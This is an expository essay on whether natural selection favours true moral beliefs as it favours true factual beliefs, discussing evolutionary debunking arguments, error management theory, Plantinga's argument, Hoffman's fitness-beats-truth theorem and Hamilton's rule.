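# Does evolution favour true moral beliefs as it favours true factual beliefs?

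## What it means for selection to favour true beliefs

Foragers who mistake a poisonous plant for food will get sick and leave few descendants, so people alive today probably descend from people who got such things roughly right. Moral beliefs look different, because a band that is wrong about what it owes to strangers may benefit from the mistake. If it drives its neighbours off their land with a clear conscience, it ends up with more land and more children.

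Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this difference is and what follows from it. Some argue that the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs removes their justification, or that it counts against there being moral facts independent of human attitudes. These are called evolutionary debunking arguments.

### How selection reaches a belief

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit these differences, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. In snowy country, pale hares escape foxes more often and have pale young, so after many generations most hares are pale. Fitness is the expected success of an organism, or of a heritable trait, in surviving and reproducing. The definition uses expected success because chance events, such as a lightning strike, can kill even a well-camouflaged hare.

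Selection can act on a belief only through what its holder does because of it. Suppose one forager believes that the red berries in a burial ground are poisonous, and a second believes that they belong to the dead, who punish theft. Both leave the berries alone and survive, so selection favours neither belief over the other, even if only the first is true. The difference starts to matter when the second forager finds the same berries on an open hillside, where he believes the dead have no claim, and eats them. A false belief can lead to the same behaviour as a true one in a single situation, but it is less likely to do so across many.

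People genetically inherit something more like a readiness to learn which foods make them ill than a specific belief about red berries. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) makes a parallel point about morality in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She finds it implausible that genes explain why some people accept a full judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" and others do not. Upbringing and culture explain most of that difference. She thinks selection could directly shape a more basic tendency to feel that a situation calls for a response, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young or a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its infant demands protection. These tendencies then influence the judgements of creatures that can reflect and use language. Beliefs can also pass between generations through teaching and imitation, which allow much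 faster change than genetic inheritance does.

### Three requirements for tracking truth

A process tracks truth in some domain when it favours beliefs there because they are true. For selection to do this, three things have to hold:

1. Inheritance: the belief, or the disposition behind it, varies, and descendants or pupils take it over.
2. Behaviour: holding the belief changes what its holder does.
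3. Payoff: how well that behaviour turns out depends on whether the belief is true.

Moral beliefs plausibly meet the first two. The dispute is about payoff, and a made-up case shows why.

| What the group does | Result if its belief is true | Result if its belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a plant, believing it safe | A meal | Illness or death |
| Avoids a plant, believing it poisonous | No harm | A lost meal |
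| Raids strangers, believing it owes them nothing | Land, at the risk of a fight | Land, at the risk of a fight |
| Leaves strangers alone, believing it owes them peace | No land, no fight | No land, no fight |

The result changes with the facts about the plant in the first two rows, but in the last two it seems to depend only on what the group does and how strong the strangers are.

The table has a weakness, because many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true at all, could not have been false, just as seven could not have been even. On that view, one of the two columns describes an impossible situation for the moral rows, so comparing the columns is not a real test. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a philosopher's short account of his dissertation, concedes that this is an obstacle to stating the debunking worry by imagining different moral facts.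 The philosopher thinks that the worry remains, partly because most moral beliefs concern contingent matters, such as how to share out risks.

We can also put the question without imagining different moral facts, by asking whether a full explanation of why a belief helped its holders has to include the belief's truth. We can't explain why the cautious foragers outlived the others without mentioning the poison. But land, numbers and weapons seem enough to explain why the raiders' belief helped them.

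By this definition, selection tracks truth only if it favours beliefs because they are true. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths use the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* a property that comes along with it. Their example is a group of frogs that signal by lifting a hind leg and waving the foot. The signal is silent, which might hide the frog from predators, and it works where noise would drown out a call. Leg-waving evolved several times in species that live by loud, fast streams, so there was probably selection *for* a signal that works in noise, and only selection *of* a silent one. True moral beliefs might likewise have spread only because they accompanied something useful. People would then be lucky to hold them, and selection would not have tracked their truth.

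Selection rewards fitness rather than truth, but this alone does not show that it cannot track moral truth. The same reasoning would imply that it cannot track the truth about cliffs. Wilkins and Griffiths compare tracking truth to foraging efficiently, since both are means of achieving fitness rather than alternatives to it. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, accepts the description of evolution as a process directed at fitness but shows that little follows from it. Such a process can still be reliable wherever adaptive beliefs and true ones coincide, as they generally do for tigers and cliffs.

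On Vavova's reconstruction, the debunker also needs the premise that adaptive moral beliefs and true moral beliefs differ. She calls this premise Gap, and thinks most people already accept it. For example, having as many babies as possible might well raise a person's fitness, but hardly anyone thinks it is a duty. Gap does not specify how much the two sets of beliefs differ, though, and a small difference would be much less alarming than a large one.

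Even if the payoff requirement failed completely, that would show only that selection does not track moral truth over generations. Individual people might still be able to track it by thinking. *Tracking the Moral Truth* bases its defence on this distinction, arguing that selection may have produced organisms able to detect moral truth without tracking it itself. In the same way, people can do calculus although no ancestor survived by doing it.

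### What kind of fact a moral fact would be

Whether the payoff requirement can hold depends on what moral facts are, if there are any.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would hold on reflection. Street illustrates this with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. The truth of this claim depends on Hitler's own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and human rights. But the realist holds that it does not depend on anyone's attitude towards the claim itself, so if everyone had come to admire Hitler, they would have been wrong even if they still admired him after long and careful thought.

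Moral antirealism denies that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes. One version, error theory, holds that no moral claim is true. The other holds that some moral claims are true, but that their truth depends on attitudes. Street's example is a constructivist view, on which a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state her judgements would reach once she had tested them against one another and against the facts. If a man thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment than his own people, and that judgement would not survive such testing, he is mistaken now, however sure he feels. Antirealists of this second kind can therefore take moral error seriously, while holding that the standard comes from the attitudes of the people who err.

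Moral naturalism is the view that moral facts are natural facts, which can have causes and effects. A naturalist might say, for instance, that being wrong is the same thing as causing needless suffering. The usual comparison is with the discovery that water is H2O. Moral non-naturalism is the view that moral facts exist but are not natural facts, and usually that they cause nothing. On that view, an act's wrongness is a separate fact from the suffering it causes, and only the suffering has effects. The Humanist contrasts moral facts of this sort, which do not explain anyone's moral judgements, with pathogens, which do explain illness.

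The two distinctions divide accounts differently. The philosopher Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what she would want herself to want if she had full information. That is a natural fact about her psychology, but it would change if her attitudes changed enough, so Street classes the account as antirealist.

Each position turns the comparison with factual belief into a different problem:

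- For the non-naturalist, the payoff requirement looks hopeless on its face. Street observes that a creature cannot bump into an irreducibly moral truth, or be eaten by one. Realists of this kind need some other connection between what selection favoured and what is true, and Street's dilemma is an attempt to show that they have no acceptable one.
- For the naturalist, moral facts are at least the right sort of thing to affect survival, and the question becomes partly biological. If wrongness is needless suffering, did ancestors who noticed it and avoided causing it leave more descendants? For the suffering of their own children, very likely. For the suffering of strangers, the answer is far from obvious. Street adds that the naturalist must also explain how people came to pick out the right natural facts as the moral ones, and she doubts that getting this right ever helped anyone to reproduce.
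- If moral truth depends on attitudes, some match between evolved attitudes and moral truth is no surprise, since the attitudes help to make the claims true. Creatures that minded broken bones outlived creatures that did not, and broken bones are bad for creatures that mind them.
- For the error theorist there is no moral truth to track. Selection can still explain why people believe otherwise.

Street takes this to be a strong reason to give up realism. Vavova thinks that doing so helps less than it seems to, because her version of the debunking argument never assumes realism. It applies to anyone who holds that morality is about more than spreading one's genes, since they have accepted Gap. She has a point, because even if truth depends on what people would think after reflection, as constructivists hold, people's evolved first reactions can still miss it, perhaps often. But constructivists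 have a remedy that non-naturalists lack, since more reflection leads towards the truth by definition. Constructivists still face the problem of how to correct mistakes, which is milder than the problem of whether correction is possible at all.

### Justified, true, agreed upon, acted upon

People discussing evolution and morality often confuse four questions: whether moral beliefs are justified, whether they are true, whether evolved agents will come to agree on them, and whether those agents will act on them.

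A belief can be true without being justified. A forager who decides by tossing a coin that a mushroom is safe may be right, but she has no good reason to think so. Pointing this out to her does not show that the mushroom is poisonous. Debunking arguments are usually similar. If they succeed, they remove a reason for confidence in a moral belief, but they do not show that cruelty is permissible, or even that it is more likely to be permissible than people had supposed. Vavova therefore uses "mistaken" to cover overconfidence and poor reasoning as well as false belief.

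Moral convergence, meaning agreement on moral views reached from different starting points, can also occur when the shared view is false. In the first century, slavery was lawful in both Rome and Han China. The two societies had little contact, so neither had copied the other, yet almost everyone now thinks slavery was wrong in both. A more likely explanation for the agreement is that owning people was profitable in both places, and a shared incentive can lead societies to a false belief as easily as to a true one. Pressure can also produce agreement whether or not the view is true. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by a research group that studies the long-term future, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the United States government put pressure on it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against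 plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may well be right, but agreement reached this way is not evidence that they are.

The essay therefore distinguishes convergence that is merely widespread from convergence that is also accurate. A realist counts convergence as accurate only if the shared view matches the independent facts, whereas a constructivist requires that the parties' own attitudes would support the view on reflection. People who started from different attitudes may have no such view in common.

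Forethought asks separately whether people who had found the right moral view would be motivated to act on it. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong is, other things being equal, more averse to stealing. Externalists think a person could accept that judgement and feel no such aversion. People could fail to act well on either view. If externalists are right, a whole society could work out its obligations and ignore them, and even if internalists are right, people might prefer not to learn about obligations that would require sacrifices. Anyone who forecasts that spacefaring civilisations will end up pursuing what is good therefore has to explain why they would be motivated to pursue it, as well as why they would discover it.

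In a note to her paper, Street says she assumes a form of internalism, on which a creature tends, other things being equal, to do what it judges it should. Her account needs this assumption to meet the behaviour requirement. Moral judgements that never moved anyone to act would not have affected survival or reproduction, so selection could not have favoured or removed them for their content.

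## How selection rewards accurate beliefs about the physical world, and when it does not

An antelope hears the grass rustle. Suppose that a predator is near in 20 percent of such cases, that the wind explains the rest, and that running away always works. Running lowers the antelope's fitness by 1 unit, through spent energy and lost grazing, whether or not a predator is there. Staying lowers its fitness by 100 units if a predator is there and has no effect if the rustle was only wind. These numbers are invented.

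An antelope that always runs loses 1 unit per encounter. One that never runs loses 100 units in the fifth of encounters that involve a real predator, or 20 on average. An antelope that always knew whether a predator was there would run only in that fifth of encounters and lose 1 unit each time, or 0.2 on average. Without that knowledge, an antelope does best by always running, so perfect information would save it 0.8 units per encounter.

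That saving exists because the best action depends on whether a predator is in the grass. If running had no drawback, the antelope could always run and would gain nothing from knowing about the predator. Sharper ears and a larger brain use up food, and if that loss exceeds the 0.8 units saved per encounter, selection favours the antelope that always runs, without knowing whether a predator is there.

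### Why selection favours false alarms

Real antelopes have to act on the chance that a predator is near. If that chance is p, an antelope that stays loses 100p on average and one that runs loses 1, so running is better whenever p is above 1 percent. At 2 percent the antelope should run, even though no predator will be near 49 times out of 50.

The share of correct judgements is therefore a poor guide to what selection favours. A jumpy antelope might notice 99 percent of predators but also run from 30 percent of harmless rustles, while a calm one notices 95 percent and runs from only 5 percent of harmless rustles.

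| Antelope | How often it judges correctly | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Never runs | 80% | 20 |
| Always runs | 20% | 1 |
| Calm | 95% | 1.23 |
| Jumpy | 76% | 0.64 |
| Always knows | 100% | 0.2 |

The calm antelope is right far more often than the jumpy one but loses almost twice as much. It even does worse than an antelope that ignores its ears and always runs. When the calm antelope hears nothing alarming, there is still a 1.3 percent chance that a predator is near. That is above the 1 percent threshold for running, so it should run whatever it hears.

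The jumpy antelope beats the one that always runs, but only because it takes fright more often when a predator is there than when there isn't one. So selection still rewards accuracy about predators in this example, but it penalises a missed predator about a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that often goes off when someone burns toast, because one that stays silent during a fire can kill them. In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed a more general version, error management theory. It predicts that where one kind of mistake did our ancestors more harm than the opposite kind, people will have evolved a bias towards the less harmful mistake.

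Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship. They reasoned that an ancestral man lost more by missing a willing partner than by making a pointless advance, and that an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who then left her than by doubting one who would have stayed. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest and that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. They asked participants what various dating behaviours showed about a person's intentions. In two studies, of 217 and 289 people, women read less commitment into men's behaviour than men did. In the second study, men also read more sexual interest into women's behaviour than women did, but this bias disappeared when men judged their own sisters.

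The theory predicts the result about sisters, since an ancestral man lost nothing by missing a sister's sexual interest. But the studies compared men's judgements with women's and had no independent measure of what anyone wanted. The gap between the sexes would also appear if men judged women correctly and women understated their interest. Researchers must also infer how many offspring prehistoric men lost by failing to pursue interested women, because nobody can measure it.

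It is also unclear whether biases like these affect what people believe or only what they do. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, argue that the theory's defenders are vague about this. If an antelope correctly believes that the chance of a predator is 2 percent and runs, it has made no error of belief. It has multiplied the loss from each outcome by its probability and chosen the option with the lower expected loss, as expected utility theory recommends. McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory then reduces to a version of that older theory. Haselton and Buss asked people for judgements rather than choices, which is better evidence of biased belief, though a cautious person may also report a judgement that differs from what she believes.

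An antelope that wrongly believes the chance is 40 percent will also run. Like the forager's mistake about the berries, its error matters only when the same belief guides another decision. Suppose this antelope and an accurate one must each decide whether to abandon a pasture where they cannot outrun a predator. Staying again carries a 2 percent chance of losing 100 units, and leaving means losing 10 for certain. The accurate antelope stays and loses 2 units on average, while the mistaken one leaves and loses 10. An accurate belief combined with a strong dislike of being eaten leads to the better choice in both cases.

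Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that evolution has distorted belief. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) list three possible sources of unjustified beliefs and harmful choices: present-day incentives that make some errors worse than others, biases that evolved under ancestral incentives, and social learning. A villager who never swims in a certain river might be avoiding crocodiles that live there now, might have an evolved tendency to fear dark water, or might be copying everyone else.

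Some distortions probably do affect belief or perception itself. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's imaginary prey animal, which sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives because of it. The comment also refers to Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases, in which human spatial vision is systematically inaccurate in ways that help people tell things apart. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people evolved an ability to bias their own beliefs and doubts in response to experience and to what they learn from their culture. If he is right, some biases are much more flexible than an inborn fear of snakes.

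### Plantinga's argument

A jumpy antelope still needs its fear to be related to the presence of predators. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in 1993 that selection does not guarantee even this connection. He thought that if human minds evolved without a God, people have no reason to think that any of their beliefs are true. Charles Darwin raised a similar worry in an 1881 letter, where he wondered whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

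Selection acts on beliefs only through behaviour. Plantinga points out that behaviour also depends on desires, so a false belief can produce the right behaviour when paired with a suitable desire. In his example, a prehistoric man called Paul meets a tiger. Paul might run away because he thinks the tiger will eat him and does not want that. But he might also run away because he thinks the tiger is a friendly, cuddly cat, wants to pet it, and believes that running away is the best way to do so. Both combinations of belief and desire lead him to escape and have children.

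Since there are countless combinations like this, Plantinga sees no reason to expect selection to have settled on the ones with true beliefs. If each of a thousand separate beliefs were as likely to be false as true, the chance that three quarters of them were true would be negligible. He concludes that if evolution and naturalism (the view that there is no God or anything like God) are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. He argues that anyone who believes in both and accepts this conclusion has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two. Plantinga accepts that our faculties are reliable and takes the argument to count against naturalism.

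If the argument works, factual beliefs are as doubtful as moral ones. It would also undermine the use of evolutionary biology to cast doubt on morality, because the biology would be just as doubtful.

But Paul's case helps Plantinga less than it seems to. To run at the right moment, Paul has to recognise correctly that there is a tiger in front of him. And if he thinks that the way to pet any animal is to run away from it, he will also run from a dog he wants to pet. To keep Paul behaving sensibly around dogs, goats and children, Plantinga would have to give him a different false belief about each, matched to his desires. Since people inherit ways of forming beliefs rather than individual pairs of beliefs and desires, these inherited ways of thinking would have to produce matching mistakes in thousands of situations that nobody has met before. The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Elliott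 Sober make the related objection that selection can only choose between variants that arise, and that Plantinga does not show that minds full of such mistakes ever did.

Another version of Plantinga's argument concerns how beliefs cause behaviour. If a belief is a brain state, it moves the legs through its electrical and chemical properties, and Plantinga doubts that what the belief is about makes any difference. If it makes none, selection cannot act on the belief's content. A common reply is that what a brain state is about depends partly on what normally causes it. A state that tigers reliably trigger, and that reliably triggers running, is a good candidate for a belief that there is a tiger. It is hard to see how the state could help an animal escape tigers if it had no connection to them.

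This reply is weaker for beliefs that are never tested against anything their holders encounter. If Paul believes that thunder is an angry ancestor, he will shelter from storms as promptly as a neighbour with a better theory of thunder. Plantinga's argument has more force against such beliefs than against Paul's belief that a tiger is in front of him.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has a similar worry about perception. According to his interface theory, people see the world much as they see the files on a computer desktop. The icon for a document might be blue and in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither. The icon is useful because it hides what is really there. Hoffman thinks ordinary objects, and even space and time, may be like these icons.

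Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a group that includes Hoffman, give a mathematical argument for part of this view. They imagine organisms competing for territories, or for food. Each option produces a sensation, several different states of the world can produce the same sensation, and each state of the world has a fixed value for fitness. The organisms know how likely each state is in advance, how sensations depend on states, and what each state is worth. They can then choose in one of two ways:

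- Truth: for each sensation, the organism works out which state of the world most probably caused it, and then picks the sensation whose most probable cause is worth the most.
- Fitness-only: for each sensation, the organism averages the value of all the states that could have caused it, weighted by their probability, and picks the sensation with the highest average.

Their example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The food worth 20 has a prior probability of 1/7, and the others 3/7 each. The organism has to choose between two sensations, which we can call sweet and sour.

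| | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if it tastes sweet | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Chance if it tastes sour | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 6.6 |

The sweet taste most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the sour taste from the food worth 3. Truth therefore chooses sweet and gets 5 on average, while Fitness-only chooses sour and gets an average of 6.6. If the two strategies compete in a large population, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction.

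The theorem generalises this to an organism with n different sensations. Across all possible fitness values and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is a third for four sensations, about 78 percent for ten and about 98 percent for a hundred. Prakash and colleagues conclude that trying to estimate the true state of the world brings no evolutionary benefit.

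The proof depends on how often the two strategies have the same favourite option, because Fitness-only is certain to do better when their favourites differ. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of a shared favourite at 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensations, and subtract it from 1 to get their bound. That figure can't be quite right, since it gives a probability of 2 when there are only two sensations. If the two favourites were independent, the chance would be 1/n, and the bound would still hold.

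Independence is a strong assumption, though, because it is plausible only if fitness can vary so erratically between states that the value of the most probable state is no guide to the value of the others. In nature, a pool that is slightly saltier than another is usually slightly better or worse for a frog, so the two strategies will agree more often. If every sensation had only one possible cause, they would always agree.

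The theorem's Truth strategy also uses the truth poorly, because it picks the most probable state and then acts as if no other state were possible. An antelope following it would decide that the rustle was probably wind, since the chance of wind is 80 percent, and stay where it was, losing 20 units per encounter. Fitness-only would run and lose 1, but it needs an accurate estimate of the chance that a predator is near to work this out. So the winning strategy uses more information about the world than the losing one. The theorem is a good argument against acting only on the most probable state, but a much weaker argument against having accurate beliefs.

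Defenders of the interface theory can answer that a real organism would not need to calculate anything, because selection could wire it to prefer the sour taste. Prakash and colleagues say they described both strategies as inferences about the world so that they could compare them, and that they think of perception differently. A wired-in preference would be enough for a creature that only ever had one choice to make.

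### Creatures with many goals

The philosopher Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, rebuilt one of Hoffman's earlier models to find out what its result depends on. In his version, an animal chooses between bananas whose colour runs from 0 (green) to 1 (black), with the most nutritious ones in the middle. Its eye gives each banana one of four signals, and its brain picks the banana with the highest-ranking signal. If the signals have to follow the order of the colours, the animal prefers black bananas to yellow ones and gets an average payoff of 0.48. The best set of signals gives unripe and overripe bananas the same label and raises the average to 0.67. This is the kind of result Hoffman relies on. But if nutrition rises steadily along the colour scale, the best signals do follow the order of the colours.

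The trouble comes partly from the rule that the brain must always prefer the top signal. An animal that saw the colours in order, and knew that the middle ones were best, could pick from the middle. Martínez himself objects that, in the model, a single cue carries everything the animal needs for its decision. Real animals combine sight with smell, memory and hunger, and what they should do may depend on things they cannot see. He bases a second model on bark beetles, which have two possible responses, each best in a different context. The beetle's sensory system has no information about which response will be needed, so the most useful thing it can pass on is what is actually there.

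*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same idea with a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs. If the frog only laid eggs, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as identical, since both would kill the eggs. But if it also ate larvae, and the best larvae lived in fresh water, it would need to tell fresh pools from salty ones, which it couldn't do if its eyes showed only how good a pool was for eggs.

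Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each simulation had 1,000 creatures, which saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green. A creature's perception counted as accurate if each colour covered an unbroken stretch of quantities, such as red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. Each creature made 100 choices and had offspring in proportion to its total payoff. The offspring inherited its way of seeing, but each of the 11 colours had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing. A task was a particular way of assigning payoffs to quantities, and the researchers varied the number of possible tasks. For each number, they ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 1,500 generations in each run.

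With a single task, accurate perception became the most common kind in only 8 percent of the simulations, which largely reproduces the earlier results in favour of the interface theory. The figure was 12 percent with 5 possible tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. In another set of simulations, the creatures had just two tasks. When the two had almost identical payoffs, 90 percent of the simulations still produced inaccurate perception, but when the payoffs were very different, accurate perception became the most common kind every time. Variety matters more than the number of tasks, so accurate perception could evolve even in animals with few goals.

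These simulations depend on the assumption that a creature's goals can change how it acts but not how it sees the world. Human perception may well work like this, since two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them, but psychologists disagree about how far this is true. A creature that could see the world differently for each goal would have less need to see it accurately. The standard of accuracy was also low, since even a creature that could only tell small amounts from large ones met it. Berke and colleagues also accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

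A simpler example shows why a creature with several goals needs more of the truth. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, works through every case in a world with only four equally likely states. These could be four kinds of berry, each red or blue and large or small. A creature that needs to know only the colour can ignore size and still get everything right. A creature that lumps all large berries together, but can tell small red berries from small blue ones, has more information but is right about colour only 75 percent of the time. More information can therefore give worse results if it is the wrong information. But if a creature keeps every distinction it already has and adds a new one without using more resources, the best result it can achieve never gets worse. Of the 15 possible ways of grouping the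 four kinds, only keeping all four apart gives perfect results on more than one of the preprint's three tasks.

Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argue that Hoffman's model predicts that at least partly accurate vision will succeed once the environment changes. Prakash and colleagues maintain that changing payoffs do not affect their theorem, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. That is true if the organism always knows what the new payoffs are. But an animal with a fixed taste for sour food cannot adjust when that food becomes poisonous, whereas one that can recognise the food itself may learn to avoid it.

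How much accuracy matters also depends on what the animal is perceiving. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper about bees and bats, separates tasks an animal can do with a short cut from tasks that need an accurate internal model of the world, and puts visual perception in the second group. This seems right for animals that fly between branches, because many flight paths hit a branch and a bat that misjudges the distances will take one of them.

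### Everyday beliefs

Wilkins and Griffiths defend everyday beliefs against arguments like Plantinga's by looking for what they call a Milvian bridge. This is a connection between the facts in some domain and the evolutionary success of beliefs about them that makes it reasonable to rely on the beliefs our evolved faculties produce. The name comes from the Battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312 AD, which Constantine won, supposedly because his Christian beliefs were true. They think there is a Milvian bridge for common-sense beliefs, such as that one has a body and that there are other bodies nearby.

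Wilkins and Griffiths begin their argument with the brain, which makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the oxygen. Selection would have removed an organ that uses so much if it did nothing useful. So the ways people form beliefs are probably adaptations for something, and Wilkins and Griffiths find it hard to see what the basic purpose could be other than getting things right.

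Wilkins and Griffiths then explain why people make so many mistakes anyway. One reason is that energy spent on forming better beliefs cannot go into making sperm or repairing tissue, so a quick rule of thumb that is usually right can be better than a slow method that is nearly always right. Another is that some errors are unavoidable when information is incomplete. The antelope can miss fewer predators only by running from more harmless rustles. They therefore count an organism as tracking the truth as well as it can if it gets as much relevant truth as its resources allow and accepts no more error than it has to, rather than comparing it with a perfect knower. Mistaken beliefs don't show that selection fails to favour true ones, just as the fact that foxes catch some rabbits doesn't show that selection fails to favour rabbits that escape.

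Wilkins and Griffiths add that we need to explain why a belief is useful, and that for everyday beliefs, such as those about the poisonous plants, the explanation has to include the facts.

The brain's high energy use does not by itself show that it evolved to find the truth, because beliefs have other uses. They can impress rivals, keep up morale, or show loyalty to a group. Wilkins and Griffiths mention a review by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, who looked for false beliefs that selection had directly favoured and found that the most plausible case was people's unrealistically high opinion of themselves. A man who overrates his strength may frighten off a rival without having to fight, but if he overrates how far he can jump, he may fall into a ravine. Selection may tolerate false beliefs most easily when their benefits come from their effect on other people, and many of the effects of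 moral beliefs are of that kind.

The case that selection favours accuracy is much stronger for beliefs about physical surroundings than for moral beliefs. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) thinks that, on any plausible account, vision evolved to detect the shape, colour and distance of things, within biological limits and with the occasional useful illusion. He goes on to defend a debunking argument against moral realism, so the accuracy of vision is common ground between people who disagree about morality.

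The concepts people use to describe their surroundings may still be peculiar to humans. Some animals see ultraviolet colours that humans cannot, and would classify the things in a meadow differently. Physicists describe a table as mostly empty space, while most people think of it as solid. Wilkins and Griffiths do not think this makes the common-sense view an illusion. The same things can be classified in many ways, but a classification is useful only if it reflects real differences between them. For example, it is useful to classify a table as solid because people can put plates on it.

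### Why physics can be right although it never helped our ancestors

Selection shaped human minds to deal with things roughly between the size of a seed and the size of a hill. Accurate beliefs about electrons did not help our ancestors have more children, so selection could not correct mistaken ones. Wilkins and Griffiths therefore accept that there is no direct Milvian bridge from evolutionary success to the truth of scientific beliefs.

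They argue that there is an indirect one. If people can trust their ordinary faculties to read a dial, count and notice a contradiction, they can use those faculties to check new ideas, including ideas about the faculties themselves. A person who suspects that two lines only look unequal can measure them with a ruler. Scientific methods are more elaborate checks of the same kind, and scientists have to justify them to one another with data and arguments that people can assess using ordinary reasoning.

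The history of quantum theory shows how the correction works. In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in separate packets. If so, brighter light should knock more electrons out of a metal without making the fastest ones any faster, and the electrons' greatest energy should rise in a straight line with the frequency of the light. The American physicist Robert Millikan thought the idea of packets was wrong and spent about ten years testing the prediction. His measurements fell on the straight line. They also gave a value for Planck's constant, which sets the slope of the line, within about one percent of the modern figure. Millikan had expected and hoped for a different result, but the outcome of his experiment did not depend on his expectations or hopes.

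Working technology provides another check. Flash memory, the kind in phones and memory sticks, has often relied on electrons crossing a thin insulating barrier that they do not have enough energy to climb over. Quantum theory predicts how often this will happen for a barrier of a given thickness, although everyday intuition suggests that it is impossible. An engineer who gets this wrong will make a chip that does not store anything. The firm then changes the design, or customers buy from another firm. This correction does not depend on people with the mistaken belief having fewer children, so it takes months or years instead of many generations.

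Selection is less effective at removing false beliefs, even very harmful ones, when people can't easily connect the harm to the belief. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. Bleeding was sometimes fatal, but this was hard to notice because many patients recover from a fever whatever the doctor does, and those who died were already ill. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared 77 patients with pneumonia and found that 44 percent of those bled early had died, against 25 percent of those bled later. His groups were small and may have differed in other ways, but counting deaths revealed a harm that doctors had missed for centuries.

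A false belief can also survive because it makes no difference to what people do. For most of history, a farmer who believed that the sun went round the earth would have sown and harvested at the same times as one who believed that the earth went round the sun, so neither selection nor experience corrected the mistake. The same mistake would ruin a mission to Mars, and a civilisation that wants to settle other planets will need accurate beliefs about much of physics and biology. Whether an accurate belief is useful can therefore depend on what people are trying to do.

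The claim that selection favours true factual beliefs needs some qualification before anyone compares them with moral beliefs. Selection favours accuracy where action depends on it and errors reduce survival or reproduction. Even there, it favours only as much accuracy as the creature's goals require and its food supply can support, and it favours a bias towards whichever mistake is less harmful.

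## How selection shapes moral attitudes without regard to their truth

When a leopard comes near her child, a mother has to notice it and then respond. Selection for accurate perception explains why she notices, but not why she treats the danger as a reason to risk her own life when she could slip away and have other children later. Biologists explain that in terms of how many copies of her genes reach later generations.

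### Hamilton's rule

A gene can spread by making its carrier help other carriers, even if helping leaves her with fewer children of her own. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when this happens. Helping spreads when

rB − C > 0

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, meaning the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a given gene as the helper.

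For full siblings, r is 1/2. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If a woman got a particular copy from her mother, there is a one in two chance that her brother got the same copy. For first cousins, r is 1/8, because three conditions must hold, each with a one in two chance. The woman's copy must have come from the parent who is related to the cousin by blood, that parent's sibling must have the same copy, and the sibling must have passed it to the cousin.

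Suppose that sharing food in a bad season leaves the helper with 0.1 fewer offspring on average and the recipient with 0.4 more. If the recipient is a sibling, relatedness times benefit (rB) is 0.2, which exceeds the helper's loss, so a tendency to share spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, rB is only 0.05 and the tendency dies out. The cousin would have to gain more than 0.8 offspring for the tendency to spread.

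Animals don't need to know these numbers to follow the rule. A woman who cares a great deal about her brother, less about her cousin and hardly at all about a stranger will behave roughly as the rule requires. Because people can talk and reflect, such feelings easily turn into the judgement that they owe more to their families than to anyone else. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts that people will feel a duty to their families. The prediction holds whether or not they have such a duty, because r, B and C depend only on ancestry and numbers of offspring.

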